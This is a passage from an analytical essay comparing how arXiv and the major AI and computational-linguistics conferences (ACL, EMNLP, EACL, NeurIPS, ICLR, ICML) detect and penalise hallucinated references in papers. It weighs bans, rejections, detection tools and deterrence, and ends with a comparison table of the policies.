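A fair test would have to separate the ban's effect from that of improvements in the models. One way is to compare arXiv with bioRxiv, whose authors have access to the same models, from June to September 2026, after the ban but before the cap. If the rate of hallucinated references halved on arXiv and fell by only a quarter on bioRxiv, the ban would plausibly explain the difference, as long as bioRxiv had not tightened its own rules in the meantime.

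arXiv could publish a yearly total of bans without naming anybody. Whether this helped would depend on the number. Two thousand bans would make authors nervous, while a dozen would tell them that Richardson was right.

### Posting somewhere else

A banned author can post the same paper on another preprint server or a personal website. A physicist or machine-learning researcher who does this may still lose readers, because colleagues look for new papers on arXiv and may not see it elsewhere. An author who only wants a citable document loses much less if citation databases index the other site.

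Other servers are also short of moderators, and some have turned papers away. Cohen (2026), who directs the social science preprint server SocArXiv, writes that it paused new submissions about AI for about three months from November 2025, partly to encourage authors to distribute that work in other ways. Cutts reports that OSF Preprints, a general server run by the Center for Open Science, had indefinitely stopped taking submissions in August 2025. Each restriction gives the other servers more papers to check.

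Bans alone probably wouldn't add much to that load. If arXiv banned 1,000 authors a year and each posted two papers on SSRN instead, SSRN would gain 2,000 papers. Yin and colleagues' SSRN collection averages about 74,000 papers a year, so the increase would be under 3%. But the additional papers might be worse than average, and SSRN's rate of hallucinated references was already almost five times arXiv's in August 2025. There are no data on where banned authors go, and arXiv keeps complaints confidential, so outsiders will have trouble finding out.

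## Penalties at conferences and other preprint servers

Several conferences now check references more thoroughly than arXiv does. Most remove the offending paper but let its authors submit others. Two have threatened to exclude all of a paper's authors for two years, but only one of them has since enforced its rule, and it imposed a much lighter penalty.

### More than 100 rejections at ACL

The Association for Computational Linguistics held its annual conference, ACL, in San Diego in July 2026. The organisers desk-rejected over 100 accepted papers after checking the final versions and finding citations to works that do not exist. Desk rejection usually means turning a paper down before reviewers see it, but these papers had already passed peer review. The organisers knew that some authors might have made travel plans.

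An automated system flagged suspect references, and the senior people in charge of reviewing then confirmed that the works did not exist. ACL didn't name the system. David Jurgens, one of the four program chairs, wrote HalRef, which raised the most false alarms of the five tools in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*. If ACL used HalRef or something like it, it relied mostly on the people checking the flags to tell fake references from real ones.

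ACL applies its ethics policy to nonexistent references whether a person or an LLM made them up. An author who copied a false entry from someone else's bibliography therefore has no defence at ACL, but might have one at arXiv. ACL's penalty is lighter than arXiv's, although its chairs used stronger language, writing that generating a fake citation with a tool is as unacceptable as fabricating one by hand.

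ACL could have asked the authors to correct the references, which would have taken minutes in many cases. But it had already rejected other submissions in which reviewers had spotted nonexistent references, so allowing corrections at the end would have favoured authors whose reviewers had missed the fault. That is a fair reason for treating everyone alike, though it doesn't settle whether rejection was right for papers that reviewers had judged worth publishing.

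ACL mentioned no appeal. Its executive later decided that the papers must go through the normal resubmission process. Few authors, if any, seem to have responded publicly, and it is hard to tell whether anyone disputes the findings.

### Nearly 300 papers in two years

Hallucinated references were already a problem in the field. Sakai and colleagues examined all 17,842 papers from the ACL, NAACL and EMNLP conferences in 2024 and 2025. They confirmed at least one hallucinated reference in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%). EMNLP 2025, the last of the six conferences, had 154 of these papers. More than two-thirds of those were in the main programme or in Findings, a companion series for accepted papers left out of the main programme, so the problem wasn't limited to workshops and side events.

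These counts are minimums because, to keep the work manageable, the researchers looked mainly at references that mentioned arXiv or one of the field's own conferences. They would usually have missed an invented medical article, for example. They confirmed 32 affected papers among the 3,086 in the main programme and Findings at ACL 2025. The organisers of ACL 2026 found at least three times as many, but they may have searched more widely, so the true increase could be smaller.

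Sakai and colleagues also listed the affected papers in an appendix. The list is a penalty of a kind, since other researchers can look up who made the mistakes, although no conference had ruled on these cases. Sakai and colleagues would rather the field agreed on prevention, such as tools that authors run before submitting, before it penalised anyone. They published that argument in the proceedings of ACL 2026, edited by the four chairs who had signed the announcement of the rejections.

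### Two-year exclusions at EMNLP and EACL

Most conferences in computational linguistics share a reviewing system, ACL Rolling Review. Authors submit a paper there, receive reviews, and then "commit" it to a particular conference. An author who is ineligible to commit papers can therefore still get reviews but can't take a paper to a conference.

EMNLP's *Call for Main Conference Papers* warned that papers with hallucinated citations might be desk rejected, and that all their authors might be ineligible for EMNLP 2026 and 2027. The conference applied the same warning to papers generated entirely by AI and to research split across too many papers. GPTZero's software checks every reference in every submission, and the chairs responsible for each paper examine whatever it flags. ACL had run its automated check only on final versions, partly because papers no longer had to be anonymous by then.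 EMNLP's earlier check is better because authors learn of a rejection before they make travel plans.

EMNLP announced the results on 28 August 2026, and Paperpal's *258篇论文因参考文献问题被拒* (2026) summarises them. Paperpal sells a reference checker, so it has an interest in the subject. The conference rejected 258 submissions by 1,166 authors. A paper failed if it cited a title that does not exist, or if half or more of the author names did not match in at least three of its references.

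EMNLP's criteria are more precise than anything arXiv has published. A paper whose only fault was the garbled MuSR citation described earlier would pass, because it takes three such references to fail a paper. A single invented title is enough, which makes sense because an honest author is less likely to invent a title than to garble a citation. The threshold of three is still somewhat arbitrary, since an author who imports all their references from a faulty database could reach it without using an LLM.

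The penalty was milder than the call for papers had suggested. According to Paperpal, the 1,166 authors could not commit the rejected papers to EMNLP 2026. The organisers said they would recommend that EMNLP 2027 further restrict only the 35 people who had more than one rejected paper. They also referred the cases to ACL's publication ethics committee. So for now, most offenders lost one paper, and EMNLP reserved exclusion for repeat offenders. If the same papers were on arXiv with the same references, and arXiv banned every author, up to 1,166 people would be banned for a year.

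The next conference in the series, the same association's European conference (EACL), has kept the broader threat. In 2027 it may reject a paper for "any unverifiable reference" and bar all its authors from committing papers to the 2027 and 2028 meetings. "Unverifiable" is broader than "nonexistent", since a 1970s thesis that survives only on paper may be real but impossible to find in a database. The chairs examine every flag, and they will have to decide whether to penalize an author for a reference that the chairs could not find.

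EACL may also impose the two-year exclusion on authors who submit overlapping papers without citing their related submissions and explaining the differences. arXiv relies on its monthly cap to limit such papers.

### NeurIPS

NeurIPS has been much more lenient, at least towards papers it had already accepted. GPTZero found 100 hallucinated citations in 53 papers from the 2025 conference, and Ansari later sorted them by type. The NeurIPS board responded that the papers' content was "not necessarily invalidated". *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the board's example of an innocent cause, in which an author gives an LLM a partial description of a real paper and asks for a formatted reference.

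That could well explain a real title with garbled author names, but it explains the wholly invented citations, which were the majority, less well. Still, the board's main point, that a bad reference doesn't prove bad research, is sound. Edward Tian, GPTZero's chief executive, told Goldman that about half of the 53 papers were probably AI-generated or made heavy use of AI. Even if his company's detector classified those correctly, the other half may have been mostly human work with a careless bibliography.

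The board had asked reviewers to flag hallucinations in 2025, but they missed these. *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a sarcastically titled blog post, argues that the board seemed not to know what to do next. It asks whether such papers should be retracted or corrected, and whether conferences should desk-reject them in future. NeurIPS does not seem to have announced what it will do about the 53 papers. An author may therefore have kept a NeurIPS 2025 publication despite an invented reference, while another lost an ACL publication for the same fault a few months later.

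The number of affected papers may also be much larger than 53. In *Phantom References* (2026), Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem ran their program RefChecker on accepted papers from NeurIPS, ICLR, ICML and the security conference USENIX Security. They counted nonexistent works and seriously wrong author lists, but not small errors such as a wrong year. About one in 20 NeurIPS papers from 2025 had at least two likely hallucinated references. At that rate, about 240 of the 4,841 papers GPTZero examined would be affected, more than four times its count, even though GPTZero counted papers with even one bad reference.

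Part of the gap must come from the difference in methods. GPTZero's staff confirmed each citation by hand, whereas Russinovich and colleagues describe their findings as "likely" and had the program recheck unresolved references through a web search. RefChecker also raised many false alarms in Badalova and Mayr's test, although that test used different documents and counted more kinds of problems. Rejecting 240 papers on RefChecker's results alone would be reckless. The true number probably lies between the two counts.

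Russinovich and colleagues found likely hallucinated citations even in award-winning papers. If the citations prove to be fake, they will count against Dietterich's claim that readers can't trust anything in a paper with such an error, since an award committee presumably examined the research with some care. They will count just as much against the view that careful readers notice fake references.

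NeurIPS (2026) now states in its handbook that hallucinated citations violate its Code of Conduct, but it doesn't specify the penalty, so authors can't tell what would happen if they included one fake reference. For breaches of a separate Code of Ethics, the handbook lists penalties that include revoking a paper's publication, informing the authors' institutions and restricting future submissions. NeurIPS may intend to use the same penalties for hallucinated citations. Authors accused of plagiarism may respond before the chairs decide, but the handbook doesn't include a similar provision for citations.

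### ICLR and ICML

ICLR, another large machine learning conference, had rejected papers for hallucinated references before arXiv announced its ban. In a March 2026 retrospective, ICLR (2026) describes a system that extracted references from submissions and checked them against several databases and the web. The system raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated the title of a foreign-language paper into English. Area chairs, who each oversee a group of papers, looked at the flags first, and the program chairs then checked every flagged reference themselves.

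ICLR rejected every paper with a confirmed hallucinated reference. At least three people examined each flagged paper, while at arXiv a moderator and a section chair do this. Of the conferences here, ICLR has described the most careful procedure, and it is the only one known to have offered an appeal for this fault. It hasn't published how many papers it rejected for hallucinated references, but it desk-rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions for violations of all kinds, so the share is at most 4%.

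During the review period, ICLR said it treated hallucinated references as Code of Ethics violations by the authors. The consequences could go beyond the paper containing them, since ICLR gave rejection of an author's "submission(s)" as an example.

The newer policy, for 2027, is vaguer. Under ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers*, a "substantial falsehood" produced by an LLM might lead to desk rejection. That term would surely cover a wholly invented bibliography but might not cover a single invented entry. The conference requires authors to disclose many uses of AI, such as help with proofs or interpreting results. It only recommends disclosing the use of AI to find literature and format references, although those uses are the most likely to put a nonexistent work in a paper.

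The best-known collective punishment at ICML, the third of the big machine learning conferences, was for misconduct by reviewers. Many ICML reviewers are also authors, who review in return for having their own work considered. According to ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, the 2026 conference desk-rejected 497 papers because 506 such reviewers had used LLMs in ways they had agreed not to. The papers were rejected whether or not anything was wrong with them, and co-authors who had never seen the offending reviews lost their publications too. This is harder to defend than arXiv's joint responsibility, which punishes co-authors for errors in a paper they could have checked themselves.

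ICML's *LLM Policy* also holds reviewers responsible for hallucinated content in their reviews. A reviewer who cites a made-up reference to show that a paper isn't original can do its authors more harm than a fake entry in their own bibliography would.

### Why conferences can check more

ICLR had 18,054 reviewers for 19,525 submissions in a year, while arXiv received roughly 135 submissions per moderator in September 2026 alone. Conferences also review a fixed set of papers on a schedule.

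Russinovich and colleagues put the cost of one large scan at about four cents a paper. At that rate, arXiv could have scanned all of September's submissions for around $1,600. Examining the flags would cost more than running the software.

A conference that checks every submission can deter carelessness with a lighter penalty. Suppose again that one unchecked chatbot bibliography in five contains a fake reference. If the conference catches 80% of these and a rejection sets an author back 100 hours, an author who doesn't check loses 16 hours on average. With the figures used earlier for an established researcher, the average loss from an arXiv ban was only one hour, even though the ban itself set the researcher back twice as long as this rejection. The figures are invented, but the conference's penalty is a much stronger deterrent unless its detection rate is very low. Half an hour of checking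 would be worthwhile even if a rejection set the author back only four hours.

### Preprint servers

Preprint servers have fewer people than conferences and have chosen different ways to cope. SocArXiv's temporary pause on papers about AI affected careful and careless authors alike. The server's March 2026 AI policy relies on human judgement, which lets people treat a slip differently from a junk paper but makes the outcome harder for authors to predict than under a fixed ban.

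Some press reports called arXiv the first major preprint server with a formal penalty for unchecked AI output. That claim depends on the words "major" and "formal", because engrXiv, a smaller server for engineering, also uses bans, and arXiv itself had discretionary penalties before May 2026. ICLR had finished rejecting papers for this fault by March, so arXiv was not the first research venue to penalize it.

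### Losing a paper and losing a year

| Institution | What triggers a penalty | Who confirms it | Penalty | Who bears it | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Proof that authors did not check LLM output | Moderator and section chair | One-year ban, then peer review first in at least some cases | Typically every author | Yes, but the terms are unclear |
| ACL 2026 | A nonexistent work | Program and senior area chairs | Loss of the accepted paper | The paper's authors | None announced |
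| EMNLP 2026 | One nonexistent title or three badly wrong author lists | Chairs at up to three levels | Loss of the paper, with further limits proposed for 35 repeat offenders | The paper's authors | None reported |
| EACL 2027 | Any unverifiable reference | Chairs at up to three levels | Possible loss of the paper and exclusion from two meetings | Every author | None announced |
| ICLR 2026 | A nonexistent work or grossly wrong details | At least three people | Loss of the paper | The paper's authors | Yes |
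| NeurIPS 2026 | A hallucinated citation | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

If a conference rejects a paper over an invented reference, only the paper's co-authors are affected. Suppose a student who writes one paper a year submits such a paper with a supervisor who co-authors twelve. The student loses her whole output for the year, at least until she resubmits, and the supervisor loses a twelfth of his.

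An arXiv ban lasts a year for both the student and the supervisor, but it affects only one of the student's papers and twelve of the supervisor's. If the ban also keeps the supervisor off papers that other people submit, the eleven other teams must post without him or wait. A conference rejection hurts people with few papers most, while a ban can also affect colleagues who had nothing to do with the mistake.

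An author whose paper is rejected by a conference can still post the corrected version on arXiv and claim priority for the result, but has to find another conference to publish it. An author banned from arXiv can still publish at a conference, but can't use arXiv to claim priority during the ban. For a student about to apply for jobs, the conference place may well be worth more, so a year's ban isn't always the heavier penalty.

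Some authors could face penalties from both arXiv and a conference. Conferences such as NeurIPS allow authors to post preprints, so the arXiv version may contain the same invented reference that led a conference to reject the paper. If arXiv then bans the authors, they may need peer-reviewed acceptances to regain unrestricted access. EACL's rule could also bar them for two years from one of the conferences that might have provided those acceptances.
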